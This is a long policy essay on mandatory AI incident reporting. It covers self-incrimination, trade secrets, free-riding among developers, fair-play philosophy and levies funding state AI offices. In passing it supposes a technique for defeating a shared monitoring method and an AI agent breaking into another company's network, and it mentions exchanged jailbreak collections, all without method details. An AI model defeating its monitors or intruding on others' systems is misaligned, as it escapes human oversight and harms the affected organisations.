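A developer that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but this helps developers very little.

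*California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a law that required drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Byers argued that stopping would have helped the police prosecute him. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the law posed too small a risk of self-incrimination to make it invalid. They reasoned that the law applied to all drivers and was meant to help settle civil claims, that most accidents involve no crime, and that a name and address are neutral facts. Justice Harlan, who provided the fifth vote, thought the risk to Byers was real but was outweighed by the state's need for the information and the small amount drivers had to disclose.

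An incident report has a similar regulatory purpose, but the developer must disclose much more than a name and address. A driver who had to write down what he did and why it was dangerous would have a stronger self-incrimination claim than Byers had.

The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so their objection fails even without *Byers*. An employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over on its behalf, even if they incriminate him personally. But an engineer who misconfigured a system may refuse to give testimony that would incriminate her, so a sensible company would have someone else write the report from its records.

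EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission was investigating a chemicals company for taking part in a cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could make the company provide facts and documents, even ones that would help prove the case against it, but not answers that amounted to admitting an infringement the Commission had to prove.

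*Orkem* is a competition case, but the Commission's power to demand information under Article 91 of the AI Act is similar enough that the same limit probably applies. The Commission could ask when a model left its restricted environment and which safeguards were running, but it could not compel a provider to say whether it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. A provider objecting more broadly to the burden of these duties would more naturally rely on its freedom to conduct a business and on the proportionality test.

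### Trade secrets

xAI's other main objection to AB 2013 is that the state would be taking its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and xAI says that the mix of data behind its models is a valuable secret. Popular AI reports its argument that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property protected by the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given a federal agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when the agency wanted to disclose the data and use them to assess other companies' products. The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing secrets submitted in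 those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute specified which data the agency could use and disclose, so a company that submitted such data in return for permission to sell its pesticide could not reasonably expect them to stay secret.

California could rely on the later period and argue that developers now know the rules. But AB 2013 became law in September 2024 and covers models released since January 2022, so it reaches data that companies collected before they had any warning. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim. xAI can also cite a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that threatened to expose the ingredients of cigarettes. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit held that drug companies had no reasonable expectation of secrecy because their industry is so heavily regulated. It would be hard to say the same of AI companies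 in 2023.

Monsanto also received permission to sell pesticides, a dangerous product, in return for its data. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said that the freedom to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for property in this way. xAI would presumably argue that its chatbot is more like raisins than pesticides. California's comparison to pesticides might be more persuasive if the model could help someone make a weapon, but AB 2013 also applies to harmless models.

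xAI must first show that a high-level summary would reveal a real secret. Its competitors have published such summaries without apparent difficulty, and Sokhansanj notes that if California finds those summaries adequate, xAI would probably have to explain why its own would be more damaging. Even a successful claim might not stop the law, since the usual remedy for a taking is compensation.

The safety laws are easier to defend against trade-secret challenges than AB 2013. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps those secrets out of the state's own public reports. A company may still worry that an office will leak its filings or that a later legislature will change the rules. *Monsanto* offers some protection against a rule change, because a state that promises confidentiality and then publishes the secrets may have to pay for them.

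## Free-riding as a ground for compulsion and as an objection to it

Even a duty that courts uphold needs a justification. The usual one is that safety information helps every developer, so each would rather leave the others to produce it and has too little reason to produce any itself. Supporters conclude that the state should make them all contribute. Companies can also use free-riding as an objection when a law binds only some developers, because the rest benefit from the compelled work without contributing.

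### Why developers report too little

Suppose a developer finds a way to defeat a monitoring method that its competitors also use. Investigating it takes good engineers off other projects for weeks, and reporting it to outsiders risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The developer benefits because it can fix its own system, but its competitors can use the report to fix theirs without having done the work.

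Some invented numbers show the problem. Five developers each have an incident to look into. Investigating and reporting it costs a developer 2, and each report is worth 1 to every developer, including the one that wrote it. Here is what a developer ends up with:

| How many of the other four report | If it stays silent | If it reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 |
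| Three | 3 | 2 |
| Four | 4 | 3 |

In an example with five developers, each report is worth 1 to every developer, but the one that files it loses 2. Whatever the others do, a developer is better off by 1 if it doesn't report, so nobody reports and all five get 0. If a law makes all five report, each gains 5 from the reports and loses 2 by filing its own, which leaves it with 3. All five could sensibly vote for that law, even though none of them would report without it.

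This is a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each company leave them all worse off. It arises when a report costs more than it is worth to the company that writes it but less than it is worth to the group. If reports cost 0.5, companies would share them without a law requiring it.

Some people doubt that a developer gains so little from writing a report. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), safety records can also protect a company in court. American judges ask whether a company took reasonable care, which can demand more than its industry usually does. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although boats commonly went without one. If good records saved a developer another 1.5 in damages and insurance, a report would return 2.5 for a cost of 2, and the free-riding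 problem would disappear.

Kierans and colleagues' best evidence for this is research on nuclear operators, in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce liability. But a company can get that protection without sending its records to a competitor, so the argument gives it much less reason to share records than to keep them.

Five companies that deal with one another for years might also exchange incident reports, each contributing because the others would stop if it did not. This works if they can see who is contributing. But when a company reports no incidents, the others may not be able to tell whether it had none or withheld its reports.

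### Sharing only with those who share

As another remedy for free-riding, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute information should receive it. These developers would tell each other what they know about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but would give commercially sensitive details of how they train models only to governments.

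In the example, a company outside the group would now get 0 instead of 4, and a member of the full group would still net 3. Even a group of three would be worth joining, since each member would receive reports worth 3 and give up 2. With these numbers, the developers could solve their problem without a law, as long as members could tell a real report from a token one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, already runs a voluntary information exchange. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the Forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks,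 which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

So competitors do share some safety information voluntarily, although this account comes from the body that runs the exchange. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) calls the agreement "narrowly scoped". Sharing a jailbreak that works on everyone's models embarrasses no single developer, but it is much harder for a developer to tell competitors that its own agent broke into another company's network.

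In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, announced plans for a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

Reciprocity can put outsiders at risk. If a careless developer contributes nothing and therefore never hears about the monitoring trick, its model may injure people who had no say in the matter. The developers that most need a warning may be the ones that a club would exclude. A state therefore has good reason to want safety warnings to reach all developers, including the selfish ones, but then developers can again benefit without contributing. This seems a better argument for compulsion than the claim that companies never cooperate.

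### What competition has done to voluntary commitments

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version drops the company's earlier commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other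 developers don't. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is the clearest case of a leading developer citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. But the old promise was softer than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic weaken its initially strong safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Anthropic now starts with weaker commitments for future models and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

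Anthropic (2026) also gives two causes besides competition: tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate opposed to regulation. The company kept the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had already introduced alone "at reasonable costs", but it doubted that it could do the same with stronger ones. For example, a RAND report found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

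The policy also commits Anthropic to disclose more than before. The company will publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Writing a report takes staff time, but a pause could make a company lose its place in the market. Anthropic's retreat is therefore good evidence that companies will not make large sacrifices alone, which supports binding release conditions more than it supports reporting duties.

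Companies can copy one another both in adopting voluntary commitments and in weakening them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. They worry that some of these companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return.

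Anthropic has also made promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models if necessary. Unlike the developers in the example, who stay silent even when everyone else reports, a company with Anthropic's stated attitude is willing to do its share but wants assurance that the others will do theirs. If all five companies waited for that assurance, none would start, and a law could help simply because each would know that the others are bound.

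Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. But a company that already does much of this work would gain commercially if its competitors had to do it too, so its support doesn't prove that such a law is fair.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

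Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House accord, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had accepted ten principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

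These promises show that a company can act first and that others sometimes follow. They are too recent to show what happens when keeping one starts to hurt the company. ABC News lists the pressures against keeping them, which include planned stock market listings and a White House that does not want to lose the US lead over China.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a more permanent arrangement, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would launch by early 2027 without government oversight, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but that nobody has yet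 said what enforcement powers it would have. FINRA can discipline its members largely because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. Without a similar law, AI developers could free-ride by staying out of the new authority.

### The principle of fair play

The five-developer example shows that a reporting law could make every developer better off, but not that a developer wrongs anybody by refusing to report. Mill didn't think the state may make people do something just because they would gain from it, and we don't usually think so either.

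The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people limit their own freedom to carry on a joint enterprise according to rules, they have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. The rules may let officials enforce this obligation, but people owe it to the others who have done their part, not to the officials.

John Rawls set out the conditions for a duty of fair play in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The cooperative scheme must be just and benefit its members. It must depend on nearly everyone cooperating, cooperation must involve some sacrifice, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. Anyone who has accepted the benefits under these conditions has a duty to do their part.

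The principle explains why free-riding can seem unfair even if it does no visible damage. If four developers publish their incidents while a fifth uses their reports to fix its models and discloses none of its own failures, the four could still benefit overall, but they would have a reasonable complaint against the fifth.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example in which your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult one day to run it by playing records, reading news bulletins and telling amusing stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days, your turn comes. You have benefited, but Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up the day if you would rather spend it on something else. He argues that people can't simply "give people benefits and then demand (or seize) payment".

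Nozick added that the principle should at least require that a person gain more from the others' efforts than he loses by doing his share. He did not think this was enough, because you might gain slightly more from 364 days of entertainment than you lose by giving up one day to help provide it, and still prefer to have been left alone.

A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that the missing condition is acceptance. The listener at the window has received a benefit but hardly accepted it, since he could avoid it only by going to some trouble. To accept a benefit of this kind, Simmons argued, a person has to take it willingly, knowing that it comes from other people's cooperation and thinking it worth what he must contribute in return. A man who refuses to help his neighbours dig a well and then creeps out at night to fetch water has accepted the benefit,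 and he owes them something.

A developer accepts the benefit when it downloads a competitor's incident report, tests for the same fault and repairs it, but only receives the benefit when its customers are more trusting because other developers have been careful. Simmons's version therefore supports a duty on companies that use a shared database of incidents, but not on every company above a threshold. This duty is close to the reciprocity rule.

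Developers are in a weaker position than Nozick's listener in one respect. Rawls later concluded, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that citizens in general have no political obligation based on fair play, partly because it is unclear what they have done to bind themselves. Unlike citizens, who do not choose where they are born, a company chooses to train a frontier model.

Another difficulty is that fair play presupposes an enterprise that people are already carrying on. In the example, nobody reports without a law, so there is no benefit to accept and no one to treat unfairly. The principle could explain why a developer should comply once the others are reporting, but it does not justify the state in starting the scheme and making everybody join.

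In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), George Klosko argued that people must help to provide certain goods, whether or not they have accepted them, because nobody could live an acceptable life without them. His standard examples are national defence and public order. The good must also be worth the burden of providing it, and the scheme must share benefits and burdens fairly. The neighbours' scheme in Nozick's example fails the first condition, because people can live acceptable lives without amusing stories.

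Protection from a pathogen that could kill thousands easily passes Klosko's test. Incident reports are only one means to that protection, but Klosko allows the state to require contributions to less essential things if it needs them to provide essential ones. Supporters of mandatory reporting would therefore have to show that the state needs the reports to provide that protection.

Even then, his argument does not easily explain why developers in particular should do the work. A baker needs protection from a pathogen as much as an AI engineer does, and nobody proposes that bakers file incident reports. The obvious reason to single out developers is that they built the model and know what it did, but this reason rests on their responsibility for a danger, which would matter even if they gained nothing from anyone else's reports.

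### A developer that loses by taking part

Suppose that one of the five developers gains only 0.3 from each report, perhaps because it is the industry leader and has already seen most of the faults that its competitors are discovering. If all five report, it gains 1.5 but loses 2 by reporting, so the law leaves it 0.5 worse off than if nobody had reported. The duty therefore fails even the minimum condition that Nozick attached to fair play.

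The companies that gain could compensate the one that loses. If each of the other four paid it 0.2, it would end up with 0.3 and each of them would still have 2.8. Excusing it instead would leave them worse off, because each would lose a report worth 1. A levy could in principle include this payment in how it divides the costs, but the state would have to know how much each company learns from the others, and any company could claim to learn nothing.

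A better reply is that the example counts only the benefits to developers, who are probably not the main beneficiaries. Suppose each report is also worth 10 to the public, because it helps officials, hospitals or other companies prevent an injury. The leader's report then costs the leader 2 and is worth 14.3 in total. Even if developers learned nothing from one another, five reports would cost them 10 and be worth 50 to the public.

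On this view, the leader has to report for the same reason a factory has to report a chemical leak. The factory's duty doesn't depend on getting useful leak reports from other factories in return. The state is preventing harm to the people downwind, and free-riding only explains why it can't rely on volunteers. This reasoning is simplest when the leader's own model caused the danger, since compelling the leader to disclose the monitoring trick would require Lyons's wider reading of Mill.

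Harm prevention also fits the existing laws much better than fairness does. In the example, every developer received every report, but in California competitors will see only the state's yearly summary. According to the Frontier Model Forum, incident reports typically go only from industry to an authority. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry.

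If a yearly summary gave developers a tenth of the value of the full reports, each of the original five would receive 0.5 and give up 2, a net loss of 1.5. All five would be worse off than the reluctant leader. A state should make sure developers benefit from these reports before telling them that they owe the reports to one another. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that reporting rules ensure that lessons reach the whole industry. Until the rules do this, the case for the duty to report depends almost entirely on how much harm the reports prevent.

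### Competitors outside the law

In the original example, all five developers report and each gains 1 from every report. If a sixth developer is too small for the law to cover but can read the reports, it gains 5 and pays nothing, while each of the five that reported nets 3. The companies that the law covers can fairly say that they are subsidising a competitor.

The subsidy harms the five companies less than it might seem. Each would get 0 without the law, and they lose nothing when someone else reads a warning. The public is also safer if the sixth company fixes its models. But the five do lose the report that the sixth would have written. If the law covered the sixth company too, all six would net 4.

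But the same cost, like the same levy, burdens a small company more than a large one. Anthropic, which the laws cover, agrees that rules on who must provide safety analyses should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The exact threshold is a matter of proportion, but some exemption seems fair even to the developers that bear its cost.

The objection that competitors are exempt has little force against incident reporting, more against costly evaluations, and a great deal against release conditions, because more burdensome duties put a covered developer at a greater competitive disadvantage. No customer will switch to an exempt developer because a covered one spent a few days on an incident report. But if the covered developer has to hold back a model for three months, its customers may well leave, and the models people use could become less safe.

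Exempting foreign competitors is harder to justify than exempting small ones, because they may be as large and dangerous as the companies covered. A state can regulate foreign companies that offer their models there, as the EU does. But it has little power over those that stay away, and Schwab and colleagues found few binding duties in the other countries they examined. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents so that countries and companies could learn from one another, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The proposal would not by itself oblige anyone to report, but if foreign developers contributed, companies that must report could learn from those developers' incidents in return.

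The American thresholds apply equally to developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. But these developers usually cannot see what copies on other people's computers do, so they notice and report fewer incidents. A company that hosts its own model and monitors it carefully will file more reports and look worse. Evaluations before release don't have this bias, since a developer can test a model equally well whether or not it plans to publish the weights.

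Voluntary bodies are also open to free-riding, since some developers may not take part. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments by the planned Standards Authority, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story. Some people in the industry worry instead that the new body will become a barrier to entry and keep open-model developers from helping to write the standards. A statute can at least apply one threshold to everyone and give outsiders a chance to object before it passes.

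### Unpaid work and displaced sharing

The five developers in the example together spend 10 on information that the state would otherwise have to pay its own experts to find. A libertarian could call this forced labour by the developers, and even someone less hostile to the state might ask why it doesn't pay them for the information.

When the report concerns the developer's own model, the reply is that investigating one's own accidents is a normal cost of a risky business. If taxpayers covered it, they would be subsidising the company whose product went wrong. But if a state told Anthropic to design a new test for biological-weapons risks for the whole industry, or to lend it engineers to investigate a competitor's incident, Anthropic would be doing public research unconnected with any danger it had created, and the state should pay.

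Compulsion might also displace some of the sharing companies already do. Because New York's deadline depends on what a company knew and when, an engineer who describes a strange event to the Frontier Model Forum could be creating evidence against her employer. A cautious lawyer might tell her to say nothing until the company has decided whether it must report. If each of the five developers was already gaining 1 from informal exchanges and those stopped, a law that would otherwise benefit each of them by 3 would benefit each by only 2.

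There is little sign so far that developers treat the legal minimum as a maximum. Anthropic, for example, describes its new public safety goals as much more detailed than existing legislation requires. But Anthropic is only one company, and publishing plans is less awkward than describing a failure to competitors.

A legislature can reduce the danger by keeping the two channels separate. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and thinks the AI industry can learn from how aviation and nuclear energy organise them. A law could require companies to report defined incidents, let them decide whether to share jailbreaks with each other, and provide that what a company tells the Forum does not count as an admission.

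GovAI would go further and pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of what it reports, to encourage early and candid reports. This might reduce a developer's loss from reporting from 2 to 0.8, and it would then report even if nobody else did. But a careless company could confess early to escape a penalty it deserved. A safe harbour that protected the report but not the underlying carelessness would avoid most of this problem, though it would also remove less of the developer's reason to keep quiet.

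## Levies for shared safety infrastructure

Incident reports are of little use unless a public office has staff to read them. New York and Illinois will charge the largest AI developers for those staff. A levy needs more justification than a reporting requirement, because the money can go to things that a company did not cause and may never use.

Proposals for shared safety infrastructure usually involve some mixture of four things:

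- a regulator's staff, who read reports, check filings and investigate violations
- public evaluation capacity, meaning government experts with the computers to test a model themselves
- an incident database, which helps people find patterns across companies
- public computing, meaning large machines that universities and public bodies can use for research

A regulator and a research supercomputer differ a good deal in cost. New York's AI office has $10.4 million for the current budget year (New York State Senate, *Adopted Budget Report*, 2026), while a research supercomputer that came online in the state in August cost $40 million (Office of Governor Hochul, *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). They also differ in their connection with developers, because a regulator of frontier models is needed only if someone builds them, while university researchers would want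 powerful computers anyway.

### Tax, fee and levy

A tax raises money the government can spend as it chooses. A fee for service pays for something the government does for the payer, such as issuing a passport. A levy falls between the two, because the money has a set purpose but payers don't receive services in proportion to what they pay.

New York already charges insurers in two of these ways under section 206 of its Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. Insurers share the general cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. This is a levy, since an insurer pays even in a year when the state does not examine it. An insurer that is examined also pays the expenses of the examination, which is closer to a fee.

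Whether a charge counts as a tax can decide how many votes it needs. Under a rule that California's voters adopted in 2010, any charge the state imposes is a tax unless it fits a listed exception, and a tax increase needs two-thirds of both houses of the legislature. The exceptions include charges that cover the cost of a specific service to the payer or the reasonable cost of investigations, inspections and audits. The legislature could therefore probably vote by simple majority to charge developers for incident investigations, but it would need two-thirds to make them pay for a computing cluster that universities use.

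The 2010 rule was partly a response to *Sinclair Paint* (1997), in which California's Supreme Court let the state charge companies for screening and treating children exposed to lead from their products. The court treated the charge as a regulatory fee, but a similar charge on AI developers, to repair harm their models had caused, would now probably count as a tax.

Federal agencies face a related limit. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a general power to charge fees let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bill cable companies for benefits they received but not for benefits to the public. If Congress wants developers to cover the whole cost of a federal AI office, it should say so expressly.

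### Who pays now

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that the new office would "assess" large frontier developers. In the final statute, "assess" means to charge these developers, though it could be mistaken for testing their models. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Department of Financial Services must assess them "in pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the clause the same way.

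The department's power to charge AI developers comes from the RAISE Act, since section 206 covers insurers, banks and virtual-currency firms but not AI developers. Section 206 divides costs among insurers by premiums and lets the superintendent choose "just and reasonable" proportions for banks, but the RAISE Act does not say what developers' shares should be proportional to. The office could presumably choose revenue, the number of models or something else when it writes its rules.

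Developers must pay the levy to operate a frontier model in New York, but the penalties listed for late payment are mild. The Act's fine of $1,000 a day applies only to missing or false disclosure statements. For an unpaid bill, the office may, after a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. Banks and insurers, unlike AI developers, hold licences that the department can suspend if payment is more than 30 days late. The licence normally ends if the company still hasn't paid 90 days after the notice.

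Developers owe only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, but the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has a wider job. The department's acting superintendent described it to legislators as a central body for "digital safety and technological governance" (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). If an official spends half her week on other digital safety problems, developers should not be charged for that half of her salary. Rent and software are harder to divide, and developers will want to see how the office divides them.

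Another question is who pays to set up the office. New York's budget year began in April 2026, but the RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and by mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Section 206 spreads any departmental expenses that the department's other charges don't cover among insurers, banks and virtual-currency firms. Read literally, it could make an insurer help pay to set up AI regulation. The insurer could fairly object to this, even though the sum would be small.

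California has no such levy. When the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in September 2025, it listed no charge on developers among the bill's provisions, so the state presumably uses its own budget to pay for reading their reports. The bill also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. According to Counsel Stack, that section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. A consortium must then report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost and who might fund it. If the University of California hosts the cluster, it may accept private donations.

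Donations avoid compulsion but bring back free-riding, since each developer can leave the donating to others. They may also give donors influence. If one developer gave half the machines, the people running the cluster might hesitate before approving a project designed to embarrass that developer.

New York keeps its public computing separate from the levy. The RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, the research consortium behind the $40 million supercomputer, and lets developers' payments cover only the cost of administering the Act. The federal FRONTIER Act would create an office but not fund it.

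### Precedents for making an industry pay

The closest American precedent concerns pipelines. In the 1980s Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline operators for the federal pipeline safety programme. The charges had to be reasonably related to the length of the pipelines, the volume they carried, the operators' revenue or some combination of these, and could not exceed 105% of the programme's budget. One operator argued that the charge was a tax, because the public received much of the benefit, and that Congress could not let an official set a tax. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the scheme. It held that Congress may delegate its taxing power, like its other powers, if the law gives the official an adequate principle to follow.

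*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) went further. It concerned a fund that telephone companies must pay into, which subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In 2025 the companies had to contribute more than a third of their revenue from interstate and international calls and similar services. Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap, and the challengers argued that it had handed its taxing power to the FCC.

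The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that the statute limits the FCC to raising an amount "sufficient" for programmes that meet the criteria Congress set. The majority saw little point in requiring a numerical limit, since Congress could satisfy that rule by setting an absurdly high one. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the contributions were taxes and that elected legislators had to decide how much people would pay.

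Congress could rely on this case to make developers fund more than a regulator. The money telephone companies pay goes to recipients that are not telephone companies, much as a levy for public computing would go to universities. But the Court ruled on whether Congress had delegated too much power, not on whether telephone companies were the right ones to pay. The ruling also does not settle what New York's constitution allows, although the cost of administering the Act naturally limits New York's levy.

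A levy can fail on procedure, as the European Union's experience shows. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends on its number of users in the EU, and no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023.

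In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set those fees. The Commission had put its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Court did not question the duty to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. New York's office could face a similar challenge if it defined "pro rata" in its first invoices instead of in a rule.

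Meta also complained that platforms with no profit paid nothing, however many users they had, which left the others to pay more. A cap based on profit would work even worse for AI, since a developer can lose billions of dollars a year while training some of the most capable models.

The First Amendment limits what a levy may fund. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company objected to paying for advertisements that promoted mushrooms in general, because it wanted customers to believe that its own were better. The Supreme Court sided with the company because the levy mostly paid for speech and was not part of a wider regulatory scheme. Four years later, the Court upheld a similar levy on beef producers because the advertisements were the government's own speech, and people have no right to refuse to fund it because they dislike the message.

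A developer that thinks catastrophic risk is a fantasy therefore can't refuse to fund New York's annual safety report. It would have a better case if a state made it fund a private body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and that body campaigned for slower development. *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990) suggests which spending a court might forbid. The Supreme Court held that the state bar could spend lawyers' compulsory dues on discipline and professional standards but not on unrelated political causes.

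### Dividing $20 million among five companies

Suppose an office costs $20 million a year and five developers, with a combined revenue of $100 billion, must pay for it. Officials could divide the bill equally, by revenue or by risk. To divide it by risk, they might judge how dangerous each company's models are and divide 100 points among the companies, giving them 10, 25, 35, 10 and 20.

| Company | Revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By risk |
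|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $4 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| B | $30 billion | $4 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| C | $10 billion | $4 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| D | $6 billion | $4 million | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| E | $4 billion | $4 million | $0.8 million | $4 million |

E would object to equal shares because it would pay 0.1% of its revenue while A paid 0.008%. A could reply that reading E's safety framework takes the office about as long as reading A's. That is reasonable for routine paperwork, but equal shares would be hardest on companies that have only just become large enough to pay.

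Company A would object to splitting the levy by revenue. If most of its $50 billion came from advertising and its AI business were small, its bill would mostly reflect advertising sales. Officials could count only revenue from AI, but they would then have to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from the model inside it. A levy based on revenue would also miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

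C would have good grounds to dispute its 35 points under the division by risk, even though that division sounds fairest, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. The scores could also give companies a reason to hide problems. If officials measured risk by counting incident reports, and C had filed seven of the five companies' 20 reports, an eighth report from C would raise its bill from $7 million to about $7.6 million.

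New York's maximum penalty for a first failure to report is $1 million, so C would expect to save money by staying silent if it thought the state had less than about a 62% chance of discovering the incident. A levy that pays for reading incident reports should therefore not charge companies for filing them. For the same reason, New York should hesitate to copy the rule that makes insurers pay for their own examinations, at least when a company's candid report led to the examination.

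A mixture of flat and revenue-based charges seems best. Each company could pay $1 million towards the routine work, and they could share the other $15 million in proportion to their AI revenue. Treating all the revenue in the table as AI revenue, A would pay $8.5 million, B $5.5 million, C $2.5 million, D $1.9 million and E $1.6 million. A would still object, but no company could reduce its bill by concealing an incident.

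None of these divisions costs any of the five more than 0.1% of its revenue, and New York's actual budget is about half the size of the one in the example. The total would matter more if other states copied New York. Fifty offices at $10.4 million each would cost $520 million a year, and many of their staff would read the same documents. This is a good argument for states to share one office, or at least one database.

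### Taxation and forced labour

Nozick rejected most taxation on principle, however small the amount. He wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". He argued that taking what someone earns in five hours is like making that person work five hours for somebody else's purposes. He didn't accept the reply that people can avoid the tax by working less, because the state is still using force to make their other options worse. He thought seizing profits raised the same problem as taxing wages, so a developer can't be excluded from the argument just because it is a company.

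Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel answer this kind of argument in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002) by arguing that people have no natural claim to their whole pre-tax income, because that income depends on markets, contracts and courts that taxes support. The state therefore does not steal people's hours merely by taxing them. Murphy and Nagel seem right about the principle, but their reply gives developers little protection against an unfair levy, because the state could use it to defend almost any division of the cost.

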